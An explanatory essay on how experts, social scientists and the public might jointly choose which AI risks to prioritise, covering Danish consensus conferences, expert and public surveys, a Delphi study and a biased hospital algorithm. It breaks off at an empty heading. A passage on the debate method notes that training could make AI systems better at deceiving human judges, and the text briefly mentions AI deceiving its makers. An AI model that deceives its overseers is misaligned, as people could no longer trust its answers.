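# Deciding which AI risks to worry about through dialogue between machine-learning researchers, social scientists and the public

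## What is being proposed, and where does the idea come from?

AI safety is the study of how to build artificial-intelligence (AI) systems that can act on their own without harming people or the environment. Most of the people who work on it are machine-learning researchers, computer scientists who build programs that learn from data instead of following written rules. They have methods for testing such systems, for training bad behaviour out of them and, in narrow cases, for proving that a system will stay within set limits. But they can't use these methods to decide what to test for. For example, a program that sorts loan applications may make few mistakes overall but make most of them on applicants from one neighbourhood. The program's error rate can't show whether this is a safety failure, an injustice or a normal part of lending, because that depends on what people think lending is for.

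Some researchers argue that before anyone asks whether an AI system is safe, people must decide what the system should do, which harms matter and how much risk to accept. They want machine-learning researchers, social scientists and the public to make these decisions together. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz made an early version of this argument in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They hold that every technological system is political and that keeping it safe for everyone it affects takes "normative deliberation and ongoing citizen participation" ("normative" meaning concerned with what ought to be). They say that scholars who study science and technology as social activities have appreciated this for more than four decades.

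The order of work matters most to anyone who hopes to give a guarantee, meaning a proof or a quantified assurance that a system meets its safety specification under stated assumptions. A safety specification states what the system must or must not do, precisely enough for someone to check. For example, an insulin pump's specification might say that it must never deliver more than a certain dose in an hour. An engineer may be able to prove that the software respects this limit, provided that the clock and the motor work. The proof would hold even if the limit were too high for a child, or if the specification's writers had forgotten that too little insulin is also dangerous. An AI system that advises millions of people can go wrong in far more ways than a pump, and people disagree about which outcomes count as failures, partly because the word "safe" is vague.

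A harm is a loss or setback to people, institutions or the environment, and which losses count is partly a value judgement. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its probability and severity. Identifying a risk, estimating it and deciding whether it is acceptable are separate tasks. For example, water suppliers add chlorine to tap water to kill microbes, but the chlorine leaves chemical by-products. Identifying the risks means noticing that the by-products might make people ill, and that microbes might do so if suppliers use too little chlorine. Estimating them means working out how many people would fall ill, and how badly, at each level of treatment. Deciding whether they are acceptable means judging how much of one risk people should bear to reduce the other, and who should bear it.

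In 1992 and 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought the interested parties together to negotiate limits on these by-products. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes what happened. The negotiators got stuck because they knew too little about the untreated water in different regions to estimate the danger from its microbes. They settled on a provisional limit, a second rule that made large suppliers collect the missing data, and a plan to review the limit in a few years.

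Better data could fix the estimate, but the negotiators would still have to decide how to weigh one illness against another. The committee wrote that no amount of analysis can determine whether a 30 percent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 percent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, yet many people would prefer one to the other.

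### What each party is supposed to bring

Machine-learning researchers know what a system can do, how it tends to fail and what they could measure or prevent with given resources. Without them, social scientists and the public might spend their time on a danger that does not exist, or demand a safeguard nobody can build. The National Academies' committee gave technical specialists a similar role in decisions about chemicals and waste. The specialists provide as much relevant knowledge as they can, and the participants make the choices that involve values.

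Social scientists contribute knowledge of how people and institutions behave, and methods for studying that behaviour. The committee pointed out that even an estimate of a health risk depends on the behaviour of whoever controls the hazardous substance and whoever comes into contact with it. The risks of AI would likewise depend on behaviour, such as whether a doctor stops checking a program's advice or a company uses a tool for a purpose its makers never tested. Social scientists can sometimes also rigorously study effects on property values, fairness or trust in government. They know how to ask a question without suggesting the answer, and how to tell whether a few dozen people resemble a population.

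Members of the public have experience of being affected, and a claim to be heard. Their experience can change the technical work. In East Liverpool, Ohio, local opponents of a hazardous-waste incinerator worried about risks that the official assessments had left out, including those from starting up and shutting down the plant and from bringing in waste by lorry. Analysts eventually added these risks, but they never took up another local worry, that if the definitive analysis was delayed until after the test burns, so much money would have been invested that the government could no longer refuse the plant.

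A separate reason to involve the public is that people have a claim to be heard, which would hold even if they had nothing to teach the experts. *Understanding Risk* bases this claim on the principle that government should have the consent of the governed. The committee added a third, more practical argument that participation may reduce conflict and increase trust. This argument calls for caution, because an agency or company that wanted only acceptance could consult people with no intention of changing its plans.

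Dialogue is meant to join the three parties through an organised exchange in which researchers, social scientists or members of the public question and answer one another. An opinion survey is not dialogue, because respondents answer questions but cannot ask any back. In deliberation, participants also receive information, give reasons and may change their minds before they judge. Since a whole country cannot deliberate together, organisers often convene a mini-public, a small group usually chosen by lot to resemble a population and deliberate on its behalf.

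### The Danish consensus conferences

The consensus conference, the format that did most to make such exchanges familiar, comes from Denmark. In the mid-1980s the Danish government created the Danish Board of Technology to assess new technologies and their effects on society. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, the Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the government dissolved it. The first dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly, who have written on the history of these conferences, note that the technology was then still at an early stage. Advocates of dialogue about AI also want the public to give its judgement before the technology is established.

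The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the Board's description of the procedure, which the Board defined as "a dialogue between experts and lay people". The Board wrote to, say, 1,000 randomly selected adults. It then picked 14 of those who wanted to take part, with as much variety in age, sex, education, occupation and region as it could get. Over two weekends the 14 studied the subject, wrote the questions for the conference and helped to choose the experts.

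Three public days followed. On the first, 12 to 15 experts answered the questions in prepared talks. On the second, the panel cross-examined them in the morning and then withdrew to write, often late into the evening. On the third, the panel read out its document. The experts could then correct errors of fact but not change the attitudes the panel expressed. The document went to the members of Parliament. The panel aimed for wording that everyone could accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a recent evaluation of the model, stresses that agreement should come from deliberation, not majority vote or bargaining.

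The format spread to other countries. In 1994 the Science Museum in London and a British research council held a conference on plant biotechnology. Sixteen lay people worked over two weekends to arrive at seven questions for the experts, Times Higher Education reported. They included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a school student and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. By 2002 organisers around the world had held about 50 such conferences, according to *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007).

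Blok studied a Danish conference of May 2003 at which a panel of citizens examined environmental economics, a field whose practitioners weigh the costs and benefits of environmental policies. The experts under examination were therefore social scientists. They defended their methods without much success, which Blok attributes to their failure to reflect on the values built into those methods. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he inferred what moved the citizens from what they wrote and what he saw in the public sessions. Even so, the case is a reason not to treat social scientists as neutral go-betweens. Blok suggests that "expert dissent conferences" would in some ways be a better name for these events, because lay people can judge between claims only once they have seen where the experts disagree.

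### Analysis and deliberation in turn

American regulators reached a similar view from the opposite direction, through trouble with their own science. Times Higher Education's *Welcome pointer for the politics of danger* recounts that a 1983 National Research Council report for the EPA called for a clear distinction between risk assessment, which was science, and risk management, which was policy. Scientists would finish their work and summarise it, and officials would then decide. The *Understanding Risk* committee was asked to improve the summary, a task its instructions described as translating scientific information into a usable form, but it concluded that this task was too narrow.

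Its best evidence came from expensive scientific efforts that had disappointed. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic chemical, drawing on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion. The reassessment did not settle the scientific argument about how strongly dioxin causes cancer. The committee doubted that settling it would have helped much with decisions such as where to put a waste incinerator. Dioxin was only one of many chemicals involved there, and cancer was only one of many illnesses. The neighbours might also care more about whether it was fair to add another toxic site to a district that already had several. In the committee's view, accurate science was not enough without "getting the right science", meaning science that addressed the questions that mattered to the decision.

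The remedy was to alternate two activities. Analysis uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation, which the committee understood broadly enough to take in negotiation and scientific peer review, is the discussion in which people raise issues and consider them together. "Deliberation frames analysis and analysis informs deliberation", and then the cycle starts again. When the Florida Power Corporation looked for a place to build a power station, its staff and an outside environmental advisory group discussed which criteria mattered and how much. Consultants applied the weighted criteria to the possible sites and came back with the results, and the group revised the weights. After five rounds they had one preferred site and two alternatives. (No randomly chosen citizens took part. Deliberation in this sense does not require a mini-public.)

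The committee recommended the full effort mainly for the few decisions where people were likely to fight over facts, fairness or basic goals. It observed that the public had long trusted the institutions in charge of airline safety, or of foods and drugs, without understanding the technology. In the National Academies' chapter on deliberation, the committee acknowledged that there was little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation, and that its advice rested largely on case studies and on its own and other practitioners' experience.

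### How the idea reached AI

The best-known call for other disciplines to contribute to AI is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell both worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and they wanted something much more specific than the title suggests. They started from a plan to teach AI systems human values by asking people many questions and training the systems on the answers. The plan fails if the answers are bad, and they may be, because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and run out of time and attention.

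One possible solution was a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge, who may know far less than they do, picks the winner. Training systems to win will make them honest if the most convincing argument is usually the true one, but it will make them better at deceiving judges if judges fall for clever falsehoods. The outcome depends on the judges, and studying them requires people who know how to run experiments on human reasoning.

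AI systems in 2019 could not yet argue well enough to take part, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play all the roles. They had already tried this informally. In one debate, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued over a technical question, one of them lying on purpose, before a lay judge who said little. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two informal games among colleagues prove very little, but the Danish Board of Technology had built in the same fix from the beginning by letting lay people question the experts.

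The social scientist in this programme measures how well people judge and finds ways to help them judge better, but does not choose which risks society should run. Irving and Askell say they are mainly discussing the values of a single person, because that problem is hard enough. Where people disagree, they suggest that an AI system should take a course that is reasonable on either view, or hold back while humans deliberate further. They leave open how humans should deliberate.

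The public also has a narrower role, which is to answer questions and judge debates. Irving and Askell expect to need perhaps tens of thousands of people for this. They would consider training them, giving the better judges more weight and removing those who supply poor data, as long as the filtering does not create too much bias. Selecting people this way makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it conflicts with the idea of a mini-public, whose members have standing because they resemble everyone else, including people who would judge debates poorly.

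The wider proposal therefore comes at least as much from Copenhagen and the National Research Council as from OpenAI. Dobbe and colleagues cite the call for social scientists as a sign that technical researchers had begun to see the limits of writing values into formulas. They also ask for channels, missing from that call, through which the people affected can object while developers design, train and deploy a system. Others had already started talking to the public about machine learning. The Royal Society's *People and machines* session, for example, presented the results of a public dialogue to machine-learning researchers.

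Involve, a British charity that specialises in public participation, and the AI company DeepMind held three roundtables with AI scientists, academics from the social study of science, ethicists and professionals who run public dialogues. Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) records that nearly all the participants saw value in involving the public but repeatedly had trouble agreeing on the purpose and methods. Their most practical advice was to ask people about particular uses, such as credit scores or facial recognition, rather than about "AI", because conversations about AI in general spread across too many topics.

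## Why not leave the choice of risks to experts?

The case for leaving the choice to experts is that they know the technology, and a few hundred of them can rank a long list of dangers in a few months. People who want a wider dialogue reply that ranking harms requires value judgements on which technical experts have no special authority, that affected people know things experts miss, and that decisions imposed on people without hearing them lack legitimacy. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Each is a reason to include different people: a cross-section of the population for the first, the people a system harms for the second, and everyone who has to live with the decision for the third.

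### Ranking harms requires value judgements

Suppose forecasters agree that one AI risk has a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people, and that another will certainly put two million people out of work. Which one a government should deal with first depends on how many lost jobs are as bad as a lost life, and on how much weight to give a small chance of something terrible. More analysis won't settle the choice, as with the cancer risks that the National Research Council's committee compared.

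Any ranking of unlike harms, such as deaths and unemployment, requires value judgements, and knowing how AI systems work does not make anyone better at them. If nobody has special authority on these judgements, the preferences of a small profession should not count for more than everyone else's. An expert who tries to stay neutral by counting only deaths is still making a value judgement by ignoring unemployment.

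The main objection is that a ranking of risks also depends on probabilities, which the public is bad at estimating. Few people have any experience of engineered viruses, or of AI systems that deceive their makers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* supports this objection with results from a forecasting tournament about long-term dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025, specialists in each subject and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) did substantially better than educated members of the public.

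One reply is to divide the work as that committee did, leaving the facts to specialists and the values to everyone. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a similar split for AI, in which the public also sets the priorities. The tournament results don't clearly favour AI specialists for the factual half, since they did no better overall than the superforecasters and both groups underestimated AI progress. Poor forecasting by the public is a reason to leave the estimates, but not the value judgements, to good forecasters.

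The division is harder to maintain than it sounds, because before anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, somebody has to define "catastrophe", which requires comparing harms such as deaths and the loss of democracy.

### Affected people know things that experts miss

The neighbours of the East Liverpool incinerator noticed risks that the official assessments had left out. The same can happen with AI, because the people it affects often see a harm before any researcher does.

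In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give a small example. They asked AI researchers to pick likely harms from a list used in a British public survey. Worse customer service came fourth among the public, while reduced social interaction came fourth among the researchers. Nobody would call bad customer service the gravest danger of AI, but people who have struggled to get past a chatbot know about it from experience.

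Researchers also notice different risks depending on who they are. In the same survey, 8 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men named bias as their greatest worry. In a Pew Research Center study, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 75 percent of AI experts thought the designers of AI took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 percent thought the same of women's.

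This is an argument for asking the people a system affects, and a random sample of the population is a poor way to find them. Fourteen randomly chosen Danes might include nobody who had lost a loan or a benefit because of a computer program.

A sceptic can answer that what people tell pollsters often doesn't come from experience, and may instead reflect recent news or change with the wording of the question. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes a survey that Brauner and colleagues conducted in early 2023, soon after new chatbots had prompted a surge of press coverage. The German public rated nearly all of the 71 scenarios at a similar level of general concern, while the experts' ratings ranged from very positive to very negative, as one would expect if they were judging each case separately.

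The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, shows how much answers can depend on the question. Support for an identically worded ban on data centres in the respondent's area was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no rules for AI, but 38 percent when the alternative was one with safety rules. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions.

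These swings are less damaging than they look, because voters with stable preferences can produce them. A voter who likes a regulated data centre best, a ban second and an unregulated one least will choose the ban when the alternative is an unregulated centre and reject it when the alternative is a regulated one. The eight questions on oversight also described different policies, so some of the variation in answers may be a sensible response to those differences.

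A bigger reason for caution is that the pollster, the AI Policy Institute, has an interest in finding voters who want regulation. It calls its research independent, but it published the poll as *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute paired most of its policy questions with the strongest objection to each option, and it published the full wording. However, its highest figures come from three statements that voters could simply agree or disagree with. For example, 86 percent of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The statement didn't include a mechanism or any drawback, so it is hard to see why many people would object.

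Wording causes problems for experts too. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Institute revised its report because of an error over how it had framed a question. Wording effects are also a stronger objection to relying on polls than to dialogue. If people answer polls badly because they lack information, the remedy is deliberation, which may also change their minds.

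### Decisions imposed without a hearing lack legitimacy

*Understanding Risk* based the public's claim to be heard on the consent of the governed, and in AI that consent is largely missing. The public did not choose the researchers and executives who now make many of these decisions, and cannot vote them out. So even a correct decision may lack authority, as a correct verdict would if the court had refused to hear the defendant.

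Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, applies this to the United States. He describes an anxious public that wants action on AI and does not trust the federal government or technology executives to take it. But he also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than government or industry to set limits on AI. If people would choose to leave the matter to experts, doing so is probably legitimate, provided that the public is asked and can withdraw its permission. That would still require some public consultation, though perhaps much less than Rose wants.

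Rose's evidence that consultation restores trust is weaker than the moral argument. He reports that trust rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 in Taiwan, where the government introduced new digital tools for public participation. But the figures come from Audrey Tang, the former digital minister whose programme they are meant to support, and other political changes over those six years could also have contributed to the rise. Rose also expects public input to "boost adoption" of AI, which would benefit companies like his employer but not necessarily citizens.

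The most practical objection to dialogue is that it is slow. According to the AI Policy Institute, the AI company Anthropic built a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, and in April 2026 it limited the model's release to a vetted group working on defence. A citizens' panel that met over several weekends would have been a poor way to make that decision. Delay can also hurt people, for instance if hospitals have to wait for repairs to their software.

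However, many decisions of this kind recur. A company could ask people in advance who should get first access to a dangerous tool, then apply the answer when it builds one. Rose would leave some matters, such as national security, entirely to experts. Research on expert opinion also takes time. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, notes that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index took its comparison of expert and public opinion from Pew's 2024 survey. The objection still holds for dangers that nobody has discussed beforehand, where experts will have to act first and answer to the public afterwards.

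### The 2026 Delphi study

The fullest recent evidence of which AI risks experts would prioritize comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

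In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw the whole panel's answers, with the names removed, and could change their ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The 24 risks came from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had sorted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

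For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, negligible and minor | below level 3 | below level 3 |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

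The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, so a worldwide collapse of democracy would also count as catastrophic. The experts went through the exercise twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations carry on as they are and take no additional precautions specific to AI. In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe under business as usual:

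| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
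| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order within the table means little, since 0.05 of a point separates the top from the bottom. More strikingly, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Its estimates were lower for every risk under pragmatic efforts, but five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent. Adding these figures up would be a mistake, because the experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe and the catastrophes would probably be connected.

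Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel's estimates "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Earlier research has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues say the panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is the difference between 10 percent and 1 percent, which a government might treat very differently. Forecasting tournaments had produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. These are hard to compare with the panel's, because at least one tournament counted only catastrophes that killed hundreds of millions of people.

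The study also shows how value judgements get into an expert ranking. In an early version of the scale, losses had to reach $10 billion to count as a catastrophe. The researchers raised this to $100 billion after a trial, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They rated permanent authoritarian rule as equal to a million deaths, but concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million. The scale left out harm to animals and to AI systems themselves. They say small changes of this sort could move a risk above or below the 10 percent line.

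Using the mean severity score involves a further judgement. An expert who is certain that a risk will do substantial harm gives it a mean of 3, but so does an expert who thinks that negligible harm (1) and catastrophic harm (5) are equally likely. The first expects no more than 99 casualties, while the second sees an even chance of something like a million deaths. Knowledge of AI can't settle whether these should count the same. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid the problem by reporting the chance of catastrophe separately.

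The experts also disagreed about what mattered most. When each could choose three risks from the whole list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure and twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have worried more about risks outside their own field, or cared about things the scale did not capture.

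Finally, the panel judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. The experts rated users of AI and other affected people, including members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave the affected people only minimal to moderate responsibility, and put most of it on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated the developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage.

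Such a mismatch is common. Airline passengers are more exposed to a badly built aircraft than the engineers who design it. But Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability make aircraft manufacturers answer for failures, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer who slows down to make a system safer bears the burden of doing so, while other people get most of the benefit. This gives affected people a stronger claim to be heard, though it does not show that they would rank the risks better. The researchers add that disagreement about who is vulnerable is largely factual, but that more data would not resolve disagreement about who is responsible, which is largely about values.

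### Where experts and the public agree and differ

The best direct comparison of experts and the public is still Pew's, in which McClain and colleagues put the same questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts were drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied.

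| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Government will probably regulate too little, rather than too much | 56% | about 60% |

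Experts and the public disagree strongly about the benefits of AI and about jobs, but they agree on false information, bias and the need for regulation. In the Pew Research Center's chapter on predictions, 61 percent of the experts and 50 percent of the public expected AI to harm elections.

British evidence shows a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024 and compared them with 2023 surveys of the British public. Both groups named disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. But 36 percent of the public saw no way AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers. The comparison is rough because the samples differ in country and year, and only 7.6 percent of the researchers contacted responded.

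These researchers sound much calmer than the Delphi panel. About 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and only about 3 percent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 percent as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to distant dangers. However, they sorted the answers into about 50 categories, none of which reached 11 percent. Existential risk and the related categories (alignment and control, advanced AI, and the disempowerment of humans) together come to about 10 percent at most, roughly level with malicious use, the largest single category.

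The two results don't strictly conflict. A million deaths is far short of extinction, and a researcher can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously while worrying most about fake news. The answers also predate much of the recent progress in AI. Still, a government that left the choice to experts would get a different list from specialists in AI risk than from AI researchers in general.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a more recent survey, from 2025, but with a weaker sample. The respondents were 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, recruited through mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers. Loakman and Lin also found that the groups worried about similar areas to different degrees. Among the public respondents, 83 percent thought AI was having a bad effect on society, compared with 46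 percent of the academics and professionals.

### Ignorance, different values or different exposure?

Scientists have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance. O'Donovan and colleagues say social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. If ignorance did explain mistrust of AI, better information would reduce the mistrust, and experts could reasonably go ahead without waiting for the public.

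The public is ignorant about AI in some ways, but this doesn't obviously make people too fearful. The MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that experts predicted much faster AI progress than the public did across 68 forecasts. Specialists in the forecasting tournament had themselves underestimated AI progress, so the public may have underestimated it even more. In Pew's survey, 62 percent of the experts but only 33 percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers. Yet the public is more worried overall. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a study in which US voters thought society-wide risks from AI were more likely and more serious than experts did.

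Knowing more about AI may also lead to errors. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites research by Said and colleagues that found people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. That finding is hard to rely on, since nobody has a correct figure for most of these risks. In Loakman and Lin's sample, members of the public who worked in technology (30 percent of the total) did not differ significantly from the rest. If ignorance explained most of the gap between the public and practitioners, one would expect these technology workers to be somewhat closer to the practitioners.

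The survey that Petrova describes comes closest to separating facts from values. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios for their likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The two groups differed in how they weighed risk and benefit when judging overall value, which they would not have done if they disagreed only about facts. Expected benefits influenced the experts' judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, while risks influenced the public's judgments much more than the experts'. This suggests that the groups want different things from the technology, or at least differ in how much danger they will accept for the same gain. The evidence is limited because the participants gave quick reactions to short descriptions and there were few experts.

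Other gaps arise because AI affects experts and the public differently. In the surveys, 76 percent of AI experts expect AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. These answers hardly conflict, because each group may be right about its own prospects. AI experts work in a growing field, while a cashier has good reason to fear for her job. This difference probably also explains the gap in concern about job losses, though the surveys do not test that explanation.

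When asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public material without the owners' consent, 31 percent of the practitioners said yes, compared with 4 percent of the public. Loakman and Lin suspect self-interest, since many practitioners have lucrative jobs and would gain from faster development. The larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives this explanation little support. In that survey, 47 percent of university researchers and 43 percent of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator, compared with 37 percent of the British public. The public's figure was lower partly because a quarter of them answered "don't know".

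Where experts work seems to affect their answers more when the question is about companies. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

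## Who decides what question an AI system should answer?

Polls and expert panels mostly cover AI in general, but the risks of a particular system depend on what its developers built it to predict. Before building an AI system, developers have to choose what it should predict, decide or optimise, which researchers call problem formulation. They usually do this in private. The usual process is "ad-hoc, informal, and fueled by intuition", according to *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). Participants tend to be product managers, business analysts and engineers, who often know little about the lives of the people the system will affect.

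### From a broad aim to a list of patients

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used piece of this software favoured white patients over Black patients who were just as ill. Their paper, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in full for their data-science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, shows how the broad aim of helping patients with complex illnesses was turned into a list of particular patients.

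The hospitals wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Finding them is hard because it requires estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme. The hospitals instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. This assumption is partly a factual claim, which could be wrong for patients too ill to be helped by extra appointments, and partly a judgement that need should come first.

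The developers then needed a target, a quantity they could measure and train the software to predict. Hospital records have no entry for "need", so they chose the total cost of a patient's care over the coming year. Insurers already record costs, and the choice made some sense because the programme was partly meant to save money. But a cost target counts a dollar spent on routine surgery the same as a dollar spent on an avoidable emergency, and it gives no weight to untreated illness.

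The developers used the previous year's insurance claims as data, which list each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. They deliberately left out race. Claims record the care people received, so someone who rarely saw a doctor could look healthy.

The software turned each patient's insurance claims into a score, which ranked people with very different illnesses on a single scale. The hospital in the study then needed a rule for acting on the score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th. Where to set these cutoffs depends on how many nurses the hospital is willing to pay for, and on whether it is worse to miss a sick patient or to give a place to a healthier one.

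### Why accuracy tests did not reveal the problem

Developers test a program's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the actual values of the target, which here was cost. This program did well on that test. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked whether the program predicted cost equally well for both groups would have concluded that it was fair.

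Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, a program that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' illness.

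The researchers then trained three programs on the same data, changing only the target, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back. For each program, they looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
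| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program was the best at finding what its developers had trained it to find. A developer choosing between them will therefore pick the cost program or the illness program depending on which of the two they use to measure success. Accuracy figures can't show whether cost or illness is the right target. To notice a bad target, somebody has to compare the predictions with a different quantity, and nobody will do that unless they already suspect that the target and that quantity might differ.

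In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) relate this to a distinction engineers make between "did we build the system right?" and "did we build the right system?" They observe that the developers of the health-care program were explicitly concerned about bias, yet did not see that their choice of target had hidden it.

The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Changing the target had a smaller effect, as the table shows, partly because the simulation used the patients' actual health that year, information that no program could have had in advance.

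The doctors did not make up the difference. Black patients received 19.2 percent of the places in the programme, compared with the 18.3 percent they would have received if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That gap is small enough to be due to chance.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. These figures describe predictions, and the paper does not report how many patients got better care.

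Martin and colleagues think that African Americans with experience of the health system would probably have prevented the mistake in choosing the target, by explaining that people can need care and not get it. This is plausible but untested. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients. A social scientist who had read that research could also have warned of the problem, if consulted.

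### WeBuildAI

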